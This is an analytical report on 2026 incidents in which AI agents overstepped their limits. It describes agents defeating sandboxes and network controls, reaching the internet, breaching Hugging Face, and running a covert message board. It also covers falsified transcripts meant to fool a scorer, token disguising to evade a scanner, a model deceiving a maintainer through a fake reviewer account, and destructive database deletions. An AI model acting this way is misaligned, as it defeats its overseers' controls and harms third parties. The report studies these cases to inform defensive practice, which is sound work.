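On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found a flaw in an old component of the package service that renews credentials. The flaw let them exchange the ordinary shared credential for an administrator's. One agent then created a lasting user account, and over the following week others installed scripts that could run commands on the service. The service separated ordinary users from administrators, and the agents broke that boundary too by exploiting the flaw. Any of the many agents holding the shared credential could have used it as a starting point.

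An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down. While restoring it, responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a fresh copy on 6 July. New workloads no longer received the shared credential, and OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed. The tests resumed on 7 July.

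The repair erased the old messages and closed the route that the responders had found, but any agent that could install packages could still leave new messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet appreciate that the board existed or why it mattered, although on-call staff had traced it a week earlier.

This makes the July board harder to classify than the May one, because by July some OpenAI staff had evidence that the agents were not isolated from each other. Staff at a large company can believe different things, so there may not be a single answer to what the operator believed.

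### Back online within hours

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet. They had exploited another vulnerability in the package service, one that OpenAI did not know about. The earliest agents that Wijk and colleagues tracked had started only about three hours earlier.

The clearest case of a defeated boundary came on 9 July. Two agents had separately taken control of the virtual machines around their containers. The second agent tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. The agent then bypassed those controls by exploiting the package service.

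By then the agents also had a new message board. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible, because nothing in the target program used the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit. Late on 8 July, it asked for ideas in a folder name in the package service. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent became one of the main coordinators and sent out hundreds of assignments.

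The same morning, agents found a more convenient way to use the internet. They were able to run their own code in a cybersecurity application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running there. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, the customer had left an endpoint exposed that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. Modal's own platform was not at fault. If the customer believed that its application was closed to outsiders, it had a misconfigured boundary of its own. The agents used the application as a base for their attack on Hugging Face.

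### From exposed credentials to administrator access

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials on the board. This was a misconfigured boundary, like the administrator's password left in the repository, because the account holders presumably believed that only they could log in. Hugging Face's access controls had not failed at this point.

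The next morning, the same agent broke through one of Hugging Face's boundaries. It uploaded a specially built dataset, and when Hugging Face's servers processed it, they returned confidential information, including credentials for the production environment. That afternoon, agents exploited another flaw to run commands on the servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

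The agents copied four private code repositories and some private data, including a 731-megabyte file belonging to a cybersecurity benchmark. They enrolled a machine in Hugging Face's private network, which got them around the protections on its source code. They also changed a private repository and proposed a code change that never reached production. Some of these steps required no new vulnerability. Breaking a few boundaries had given the agents production credentials with many rights, and many systems let them in because those credentials were valid.

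The attack had already lost most of its agents when Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. A large share of them stopped running at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think some outside process probably killed them.

OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and continued until 19 July. That day they took control of a server cluster in the company's cloud and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate run in which another internal model found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to create a new administrator credential for itself. OpenAI therefore had to deal with what the agents had left in its systems as well as the flaws that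 had let them in. An alert about the activity in its infrastructure finally led the company to investigate, and a day later it connected its agents with the intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to turn that vulnerability into a working attack. Some of the vulnerabilities allow no such attack, and the test's designers could not always tell which. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

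An unsolved task may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, or at least 269 tasks, cannot be exploited in the intended way. If that is right, models have received credit for about 70 or more of these tasks, presumably by finding another route to the flag. But the estimate may be too high.

The targets were existing software, so an agent stuck on an impossible task would often think of downloading another version or looking for instructions online. The package service was the obvious place to try. There the agent could see traces of other agents' activity, and later their messages.

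OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than any available in its products, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board. Part of the reason is that they had more chances to find it. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of finding the board in each hour would find it about 21 per cent of the time in a day and about 62 per cent of the time in four days. The research model also rarely gave up, even when it had concluded that there was nothing to find. OpenAI had trained it to persist, which is useful on hard tasks but harmful on impossible ones.

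### What training had rewarded

A stuck agent could also have submitted nothing. To understand why so many started attacking the systems around them, OpenAI reviewed the models' training records and found cases where similar behavior had been rewarded.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the library, gained access to the original and copied it into its answer. In another task, an agent had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a practice social media site, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser ran with the highest privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Both agents received a reward during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes rewarded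 behaviour more likely.

Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during that run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that another agent was not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this resulted from training with an official collaboration tool, which had taught the models that working with other agents helps.

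The research model was in training while agents were using the May message board and reaching the internet through the package service. Rebuilding the service in July removed the messages, but the model kept whatever it had learned. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of a new board more obvious to the model.

That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI reached it by reviewing old records. Nobody has trained the same model without these episodes to see whether it would have behaved differently, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack. OpenAI points out that it often wants an agent to find a shortcut, so training cannot fix the problem just by penalising every solution the designers did not foresee.

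### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The instructions told each agent to exploit its target only through one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. They authorised an attack only on the target, as many agents acknowledged in their reasoning. The agents therefore disregarded an instruction throughout the intrusion, but the intrusion was not an instruction breach in the strict sense, because Hugging Face's settings did not permit it either. The instruction was the only limit on just one thing, how an agent obtained its flag.

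Within hours of starting the July board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could calculate the right one for any task. They could apparently have submitted these flags and passed, since OpenAI, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. There was no such scorer, but they spent much of the next few days trying to deceive it.

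The warning may have made matters worse. If the agents had known that nobody would check, many might have submitted the calculated flags and stopped, leaving OpenAI with inflated test scores, a much smaller problem than an intrusion. Like the false statement about internet access in Anthropic's tests, the warning described the environment inaccurately, and agents acted on the description.

The two investigations disagree about what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they wanted to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, and treats this as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They used AI tools to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. The tools labelled 97 agents as interested in the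 scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When the tools assigned each agent one main motive, about 60 per cent were labelled as wanting to understand or reach the scorer and about 30 per cent as wanting solutions or records.

These numbers are rough. The investigators did not have time to examine the labels in detail, and the categories overlap, because an agent might want to read another's records to see how the scorer had treated them. Still, the investigators' explanation fits better than OpenAI's with what the agents already had on 11 July, because an agent that can calculate its flag and believes its task is impossible has little use for a solution. OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier days, when agents were asking on the board for public material about the exercises. The agents' aim may have changed as they learned more.

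The disagreement matters because the agents' motive affects what could have helped prevent the attack. If they wanted solutions, keeping the answers out of their reach would have removed much of their reason to attack. If they wanted to understand the scorer, hiding the answers would have achieved little, but telling them truthfully how the scorer worked might have helped.

Neither motive fully explains why agents worked for each other. The tools found a wish to help other agents in 21 of the 100. On the board, agents had volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, such as shutting down their target to see whether an easier version would replace it. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this unless it considered its task lost anyway, as some volunteers did. OpenAI's explanation that training for teamwork had carried over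 to strangers seems more natural here.

### What the two investigations could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could examine only the period it set, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and how well the company's safeguards worked. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they indicate otherwise.

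The investigators delegated much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did not notice them lying but could not rule it out. The transcripts had also been open to tampering, and in about 7 per cent of them agents had falsified the record of some of their tool calls, apparently in small tests of ways to fool the scorer. The investigators believe they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, so the broad course of events is much better established than the motive of any one agent.

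OpenAI had fuller access, including to the training records, but it was investigating itself. It stands to benefit from the finding that its production safeguards would have caught the agents, and the independent team neither tested that finding nor saw OpenAI's report before publication. The two accounts also differ on some details, such as the 10 July discovery, where OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials and Wijk and colleagues mention two.

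A more serious doubt concerns OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier produced by a rare combination of events. Nolan (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the events closely resembled the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had not disclosed this and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, although the technical report was about Hugging Face and did not promise to list every incident. A second case makes the combination look less rare. Researchers at OpenAI had also told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

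### A DNS filter passed in September

After July, OpenAI began restricting outbound connections from its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. It put risky workloads behind two independent layers of network isolation and started to isolate, restrict or replace the shared services that agents could still reach. But on 20 September 2026, an agent got past a DNS filter. DNS translates website names into numerical addresses, and a DNS filter refuses to translate names that are off limits.

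The classification of this case depends on what the filter did. If the agent exploited a flaw to get around a filter that would have refused its request, it defeated a boundary, as the agents had in July. If the filter's rules never covered the agent's route, the boundary was misconfigured, even though OpenAI had only just tightened its network. In both cases a second control would have been needed to stop the connection, because a DNS filter controls how a machine looks up an address but doesn't block connections to it.

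## Instructions disregarded within access the agent had been given

AISI, the UK institute that tested Mythos 5, gave its agents an internet connection so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to defeat network controls to get online. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 19 actions that its agents took on the live internet without AISI's approval between 25 and 28 July 2026, in ten of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Some of these actions were aimed at real people. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

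AISI had given the agents almost no instructions about how to use the internet, so this case is not a clear example of agents ignoring instructions while using access their operator had given them. Clearer examples come from coding tools and personal assistants in everyday use, but the evidence for those is much thinner.

### What AISI had told its agents

Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes some of the prompts, in which AISI asked the model to imagine that it was a security expert in a capture-the-flag contest, named three connected environments, and told it to break into all three and retrieve the flag. One prompt listed the available tools and how to install more. AISI acknowledges that it did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or help) or to be careful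 when they might be dealing with real people. It had not seen the need, partly because the developers had trained these models to follow written standards of conduct.

Some prompts also mistakenly declared the intended way into the network out of scope, so an agent that obeyed them had no permitted way to finish the task. Gooding notes in *UK Cyber Test*, an article published by the security company Socket, that this happened in the two most serious runs. The mistake explains only part of the behavior, because in other runs agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

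Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told Inside AI Policy that the behaviour was "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but broke no explicit prohibition. It therefore crossed an unwritten limit rather than breaching an instruction. AISI had given permission to use the internet, but it could not waive limits set by other parties. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service, and one agent used the anonymity network Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions.

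AISI thinks clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7 partly support this, since an operator's note prohibiting access stopped that model every time. Schneier doubts that better wording can work in general, because so much depends on context that the models don't grasp. He compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody expected. Around the same time, the media reported that an agent in Australia, asked to book its user a place in an early gym class, had hacked the gym's system and removed somebody else's booking, which few users would think to forbid.

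An operator can often list what an agent is permitted to do, even though Schneier is right that nobody can list every forbidden act. An instruction to attack only the three named environments, and to use the internet only to download tools, would have prohibited fake identities and malicious code without mentioning either. Access controls follow the same principle when they start from no access and grant permissions case by case.

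In October, three US agencies (the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices that call such events "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the agencies define the term as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The term is useful for collecting reports but too broad for choosing a fix, because it can cover both an ignored instruction and a breached firewall.

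### Thirty-four hours on a stranger's project

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding, Mythos 5 searched the public internet for terms associated with the fictional network and found two real developers and a software project that matched by coincidence. It wrongly concluded that the simulated network would automatically download updates from this project, so any malicious code the project accepted would reach the target. Attacking a target through software it gets from someone else is called a supply-chain attack.

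The model hid the code behind a plausible bug fix and submitted it to the project. It sent messages and files under invented names, and planted hidden instructions meant to make other people's coding agents run a harmful script. A GitHub user became suspicious and tested the code in an isolated container, where the model could briefly run commands. SC Media (2026) identifies the user as Sinan Can Demir and reports that he warned the project's maintainer about the malware.

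The model denied the accusation and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), it planned to leave a few minutes between the two accounts' comments so that they would not look coordinated. It also edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm in any of the runs, but says several attempts failed only narrowly, because of people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

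The agent chose this project by mistake but deceived the project's maintainer deliberately. The deception doesn't show that the agent thought he was real, because it could also have planned to deceive someone it took for a character in an exercise. AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### What ten runs out of 122 can show

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no such action by the remaining five models, which had 44 runs in total, or about nine each. A model that went out of bounds in a fifth of its runs, roughly Mythos 5's rate, would still have about a 13 per cent chance of staying within bounds for nine runs. A clean record for any one of these five models is therefore weak evidence that it is safer. According to Kumari, AISI later saw other models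 carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests.

The ten runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. The count may therefore overstate how often agents would have thought of such actions on their own.

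It also isn't a failure rate for products, because AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers, given the agents open internet access and set a hard task that a prompt error sometimes made harder. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found it "entirely unsurprising" that models in this set-up attacked real targets. The set-up explains how the attacks were possible, but not why agents with the same kind of connection stayed within bounds in the other 112 runs, or why Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed so much.

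### A result for Slack that ended up on GitHub

In a case OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, the agent did have an explicit instruction. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved the long-standing Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement.

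OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a vulnerability before publishing its result.

The model disregarded its operator's instruction, but the settings did not permit the posting either, so this was a defeated boundary. If the connection had been open, the same decision would have been an instruction breach. OpenAI says that earlier models failed to find a vulnerability and gave up on the GitHub submission. This suggests that they too were inclined to follow the contest's instructions, and that the sandbox prevented any consequences until a more capable model was used.

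OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. No very valuable secret seems to have leaked, but the case shows why a limit on publishing is hard to enforce once something has been published.

OpenAI also describes smaller cases in which the model mostly used permissions it already had. When a computing resource disappeared, the model began logging in to its user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried to log in to colleagues' machines, but failed. In another session, its commands kept hanging, so it issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but that command also timed out. OpenAI mentions no instruction against either action, but a sensible employee would have known not to take them.

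### Four losses in everyday use

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent had access to the application's live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate development and production databases. Lemkin said he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development and production databases. If Lemkin's account is right, this was an instruction breach in the strict sense.

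The case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is less clear. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed employees, that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon disputed the cause, blaming a user whose role had broader permissions than expected. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and said the event had affected one service, a cloud cost-tracking tool, in a single region.

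Amazon's explanation is compatible with the newspaper's, because the agent decided to delete the environment and its permissions allowed it to. Neither account includes an instruction forbidding the deletion, so there is no basis for calling this an instruction breach. If the engineers believed that the role could not delete the environment, the permission boundary was misconfigured.

In February 2026, the AI assistant OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had connected OpenClaw, which is open source and runs on the user's own computer, to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. Its access let it archive and delete emails itself. When it started deleting, she messaged it from her phone to stop, but it continued, so she ran to the computer and shut it down there. Yue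 said the arrangement had worked well on a smaller test inbox.

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted his production database. He was using Cursor with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. While working in the staging environment, the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the production data and its backups, so the deletion removed both. Crane said the agent had standing instructions not to take destructive steps unless asked. Railway later recovered the data.

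### Overridden, misread or dropped

A model that acts against an instruction may have understood it and gone ahead, may have misunderstood what it covered, or may no longer have had access to it. OpenAI's post gives an example of the first. Its model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner blocked it for using an authentication token. The model disguised the token and told both the user and itself that this was to get past the scanner. The scanner was a technical control rather than an instruction, but the model plainly understood that it was meant to prevent what the model was doing.

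The PocketOS deletion looks more like a misreading. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it got the facts wrong but may still have understood the rule, though a rule against destructive steps should have stopped it in staging too. In the NanoGPT case, the model may have misjudged which of two conflicting instructions had priority. That could reasonably excuse its first attempt to reach GitHub, but hardly the following hour, when the model should have taken the blocked connection as a reminder that OpenAI did not want the result to leave.

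Yue thinks the agent lost her request to wait for approval through compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at each step, and when a session outgrows that limit, many harnesses compact it by replacing the older part with a summary. She thinks her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and that the summary left out her request. The agent would then still have had the task of cleaning up the inbox, but no instruction to wait.

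An instruction can also lose its effect while it is still in the model's context. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 replays, the reminder about scope stopped working after only three further steps. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that a model it had trained to remember them stayed within bounds for longer. It is unclear from this finding how often the instruction was missing from the context and how often the model had stopped giving it weight.

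To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs the exact text the model had when it acted. If the instruction is missing from that text, it had dropped out of the context. Otherwise, the investigator can replay the step many times with a plainer instruction. A model that misunderstood the first version should now mostly comply, while a model that was overriding it should mostly still disregard it. The harness can restore a dropped instruction after each compaction, and the operator can reword an ambiguous one. If the model overrides clear instructions, only a control outside the model will help, such as a narrower credential or an approval step.

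AISI ran a similar experiment in its follow-up on Mythos 5, published in October and described in the Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Researchers added a warning that the target was a real outsider to a standard compaction summary of the model's actions so far, then either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. The attack rate did not fall. When asked, the model would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out.

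Forgetting cannot explain this, because the information was in the summary. The model often justified itself by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real, as a merely confused model should sometimes have done. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, which is close to the biased reasoning that Anthropic described. This kind of misreading is a way of overriding the instruction, so describing the facts more plainly will not prevent it.

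Even so, the experiment tested the model's response to a warning rather than an order. The Indian Express describes edits that revealed the target's identity to the model but mentions none that forbade the attack. A model that continues after learning that an action is harmful might still obey a direct prohibition.

### A key that nobody meant the agent to use

The PocketOS credential is the hardest part of these incidents to classify. According to Crane, someone had created it to manage the company's web domains, and nobody at the company knew it could also delete storage volumes. It was in a file the agent could read, and Railway accepted it.

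Like the administrator's password left in the repository, this credential suggests a misconfigured boundary. Crane was wrong about both limits he thought prevented the deletion, because the agent could reach the credential and the credential allowed more than he thought. If the standing rules covered the deletion, the agent also breached its instructions.

One can object that this excuses the agent too readily. Someone who finds a key under a doormat and walks in has not been invited, and we would not describe the event mainly as a failure of key storage. The legal test that Kerr favours supports this objection. If a password is meant to verify who is asking for access, a stranger who enters it has bypassed that check, even if the computer lets them in. On that view, using a found credential is closer to defeating a boundary than to crossing an open one.

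The objection is strong when the credential clearly belongs to someone else, as with an administrator's personal password. It is weaker in a company's own code repository, where agents routinely use credentials that developers have put in files for that purpose. An agent often cannot tell whether a credential was left for it or left by accident, but it can usually tell what it needs the credential for. An agent that looks for new permissions so that it can delete something has already gone beyond its task, and should ask before using what it finds.

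"Misconfigured boundary" remains the better label for choosing a fix, because removing the file or narrowing the credential would have prevented the deletion. Whether the agent behaved badly depends on what it had reason to think the credential was for.

Gooding reports that in the AISI runs, one Mythos 5 agent exposed a GitHub credential in a public post, and agents in other runs found it and took control of the account. An agent had created the account, so no person's credential was exposed. The runs were separate but connected through the open internet, so a credential exposed in one run gave agents in other runs access they had not started with. An operator who listed each agent's permissions at the start of a run would have missed this access.

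### Victims' accounts and agents' confessions

The Replit, OpenClaw and PocketOS cases rest mainly on what the person who lost the data posted online. None of the three people published a full record, with the complete transcript, the permissions in force and the exact text the model was reading when it acted. Lemkin and Crane were also customers with a complaint, and had reason to stress how clearly they had forbidden the action. Yue's account is somewhat more credible in this respect because she blamed herself, calling it a rookie mistake. But her explanation that compaction caused the failure is one user's inference, and nobody has published a replay that tests it.

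Such accounts also reach the public only when something goes badly wrong. People don't post about a coding agent that respected a freeze or deleted a file nobody missed. These cases can show that a kind of failure occurs, but measuring how often it occurs takes controlled tests of how well models follow instructions.

The agents' own explanations are even weaker evidence, although the press has quoted them widely. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had violated. When Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes and that it had violated the instruction. If Yue's explanation is right, the agent did not have the instruction when it deleted the emails. It may have "remembered" the rule only because her question had just repeated it.

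A model that explains an action afterwards writes new text based on the transcript and the question. It has no separate record of why it chose the action. An angry user who asks why it broke a rule will probably get an apology, whether or not the rule had anything to do with what happened. AISI's experiment gives another reason to doubt these explanations, because Mythos 5's justifications often did not match its actions even when the researchers asked before the attack.

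Some of what an agent says after an incident can be checked. Lemkin restored his data, which disproved the agent's claim that it was lost. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not verified whether the volume belonged only to staging, and a log of its commands would show whether it had looked.

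## Least privilege and isolated environments

Operators can use least privilege to limit what an agent's credentials allow, and an isolated environment to limit which systems the agent can reach. Neither control depends on the model following instructions. An instruction to leave a database alone can drop out of the model's context, or stay there and stop affecting what the model does, but a credential without the right to delete works the same way in either case. Operators must configure both controls correctly, and both fail if the agent finds a flaw in the software that enforces them.

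### What a narrow credential leaves out

An operator can limit a credential by task, so that an agent repairing a script may run that script but not create user accounts. The operator can also limit it by resource, to one database, folder or repository. Read-only access is enough for an agent that summarises logs or suggests edits. A credential can also be set to expire, ideally when the task ends. A company can apply the resource limit across all its systems by separating test systems from production, so that the agent works on a copy and has no credentials for the live system.

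These limits also determine how far a break-in spreads. OpenAI reports that during the Hugging Face intrusion, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials belonging to a production machine. It could read information about that machine and its workload, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent, which had broken into the same kind of server, used a different credential that could read a secret belonging to Hugging Face's access management tool. The agent used that secret to list about 54 destinations and gain administrator-level rights to inspect a cluster.

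Time limits on credentials help less against agents than one might hope. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first extracted information from a worker, so a credential that expired after an hour would still have been valid. Expiry also achieves little while the agent controls the machine that receives the replacement. For example, the agents' script on Hugging Face's workers collected temporary credentials whenever a worker started. Still, the tokens that agents obtained from OpenAI's rebuilt package service on 9 July were valid for a year, for no good reason.

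### Deletions and narrower credentials

Nothing automatically separated development from production when Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. A credential that opened only a development copy would have kept the agent from connecting to the live data. Lemkin says he had declared a freeze. Read-only access during that freeze would have blocked the deletion while still letting the agent look at live records to diagnose a fault.

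Even with a narrower credential, the agent could have changed the live database through code it had written, if it could also publish new versions of the application. But it would have been unlikely to delete something by mistake that way, so the narrower credential would very probably have been enough.

Summer Yue had asked OpenClaw for suggestions about her inbox, a task that doesn't require permission to delete email. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted anything, even after losing her instruction. She would then have had to delete the emails herself, or give the agent permission to do so for a few minutes after reading its suggestions.

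In the PocketOS case, the agent found another credential in an unrelated file, so narrowing its own credential would not have prevented the deletion. Railway would have refused the deletion if the credential the agent found had covered only web domains, its intended purpose. Least privilege therefore has to cover every credential an agent can reach, including those that nobody issued to it. An operator can search the agent's files for these credentials before the agent starts work. Backups on a separate volume, under a credential the agent couldn't reach, would have made the deletion much easier to undo.

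### Walls around the machine and the network

Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape one of the package service's containers and take over the machine it ran on. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to break the software that simulates the hardware to escape.

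Isolation can also limit the damage from an action it doesn't prevent. IT Brief New Zealand reported that when OpenAI's long-running model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, the command could have reached only the processes in the model's own pod, a group of containers that run together.

The basic network control is a default-deny rule, which blocks every outbound connection except those to listed destinations. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency team, passes on similar advice to ordinary organisations, which is to allow approved addresses and restrict outbound connections to what is necessary.

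A network rule has to be outside the agent's machine and beyond the reach of its credentials. An agent with full control of a machine can switch off a firewall on that machine. OpenAI enforced its network boundary outside the containers, and on 9 July the boundary blocked a direct connection by an agent that had already taken over the virtual machine around its container. Ten days later, however, agents with stolen cloud credentials created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud. The load balancers, which accept traffic and pass it on to other machines, potentially exposed some of the company's internal research infrastructure to the internet.

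### Would a connection test have been enough at Irregular?

Anthropic thinks none of its four incidents would have occurred if Irregular's test environments had been isolated as intended. The two companies also needed a way to discover that the isolation had failed.

Testing for internet access by loading a web page from each agent's container would probably have missed two of the three openings. In July, Anthropic said that careful validation of all internet access paths would have helped surface the problem sooner. Validating all of them would require a tester to try every machine in the exercise, including the targets, with every credential an agent might find there.

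A default-deny rule depends less on what the tester thinks of in advance. It would have stopped Opus 4.7 and the research model at the edge if it had covered the whole exercise network. Covering only the agents' containers would have left the target machines' connections open, and the research model would still have got out. Whether the rule would have stopped Mythos 5 depends on what the model's credentials gave access to. If they unlocked a relay on the list of approved destinations, the rule would have let the traffic through.

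Anthropic now asks outside testers to combine least privilege with isolated environments. By default, a hacking test may connect only to the model's API, the interface through which the harness exchanges text with the model. The API keys stay outside the test environment so the agent can't get them. Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation.

They should also have the model look for a way out beforehand. It should first examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test should run under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a much better test than trying to load a web page. Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run in which nobody had asked it to look for an exit, so a fairly short search by the same model would probably have found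 the opening.

The problem affected other customers besides Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had gone online from a misconfigured Irregular environment and broken into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Irregular had told OpenAI of related incidents involving other laboratories. One mistake by a shared supplier can affect every laboratory that uses it, but any one customer could have found the mistake through a thorough check and warned the rest.

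### The package service as an indirect path

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's package service had its own internet access, which was meant only for downloading packages. Nothing effectively enforced that restriction, and agents exploited flaws in the service to make it send requests to other addresses.

The sandbox could not contact the internet directly, but the network rules let an agent contact the service and let the service contact the internet. A check for direct connections alone would have missed this route. The service resembles Hardy's compiler, which used its own authority to write where a user had told it to. OpenAI calls such routes "transitive paths". An operator can find them by drawing each system as a point, with an arrow to every system it can send requests to. An agent may be able to reach anything at the end of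 a chain of arrows from its sandbox, unless some system along the chain reliably refuses to pass requests on.

The ban on direct connections was therefore working on 9 July, and the package service was the remaining route to the internet. An agent didn't need to take over its virtual machine to use that route, because others had reached the internet through the service the day before.

A default-deny rule on the service's own connections would have closed much of the gap. The first outside page that agents reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker, which would not have belonged on a list of allowed package sources. But package sources carry risks too, because outsiders can often upload to them. Agents stored files in a user's account at an outside platform for software packages, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and had the package service fetch them. On 13 July, one of these files helped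 them run their own code on the service. The rule would not have stopped this if the platform had been on the list.

Hugging Face might have been on such a list as well, since it hosts datasets that researchers use. A list of destinations controls where traffic goes but not what an agent does there. In May, agents had used the permitted web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's credentials. A rule that allowed reading pages but blocked changes could have stopped that.

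OpenAI could also have given the service no internet connection. Staff would copy the necessary packages beforehand into a store that agents could read from but not write to. An agent that took over the store would still be offline, unless the store was connected to another system that was online. But agents would lack any package that staff had not thought to include.

### Why removing the credential did not end the messages

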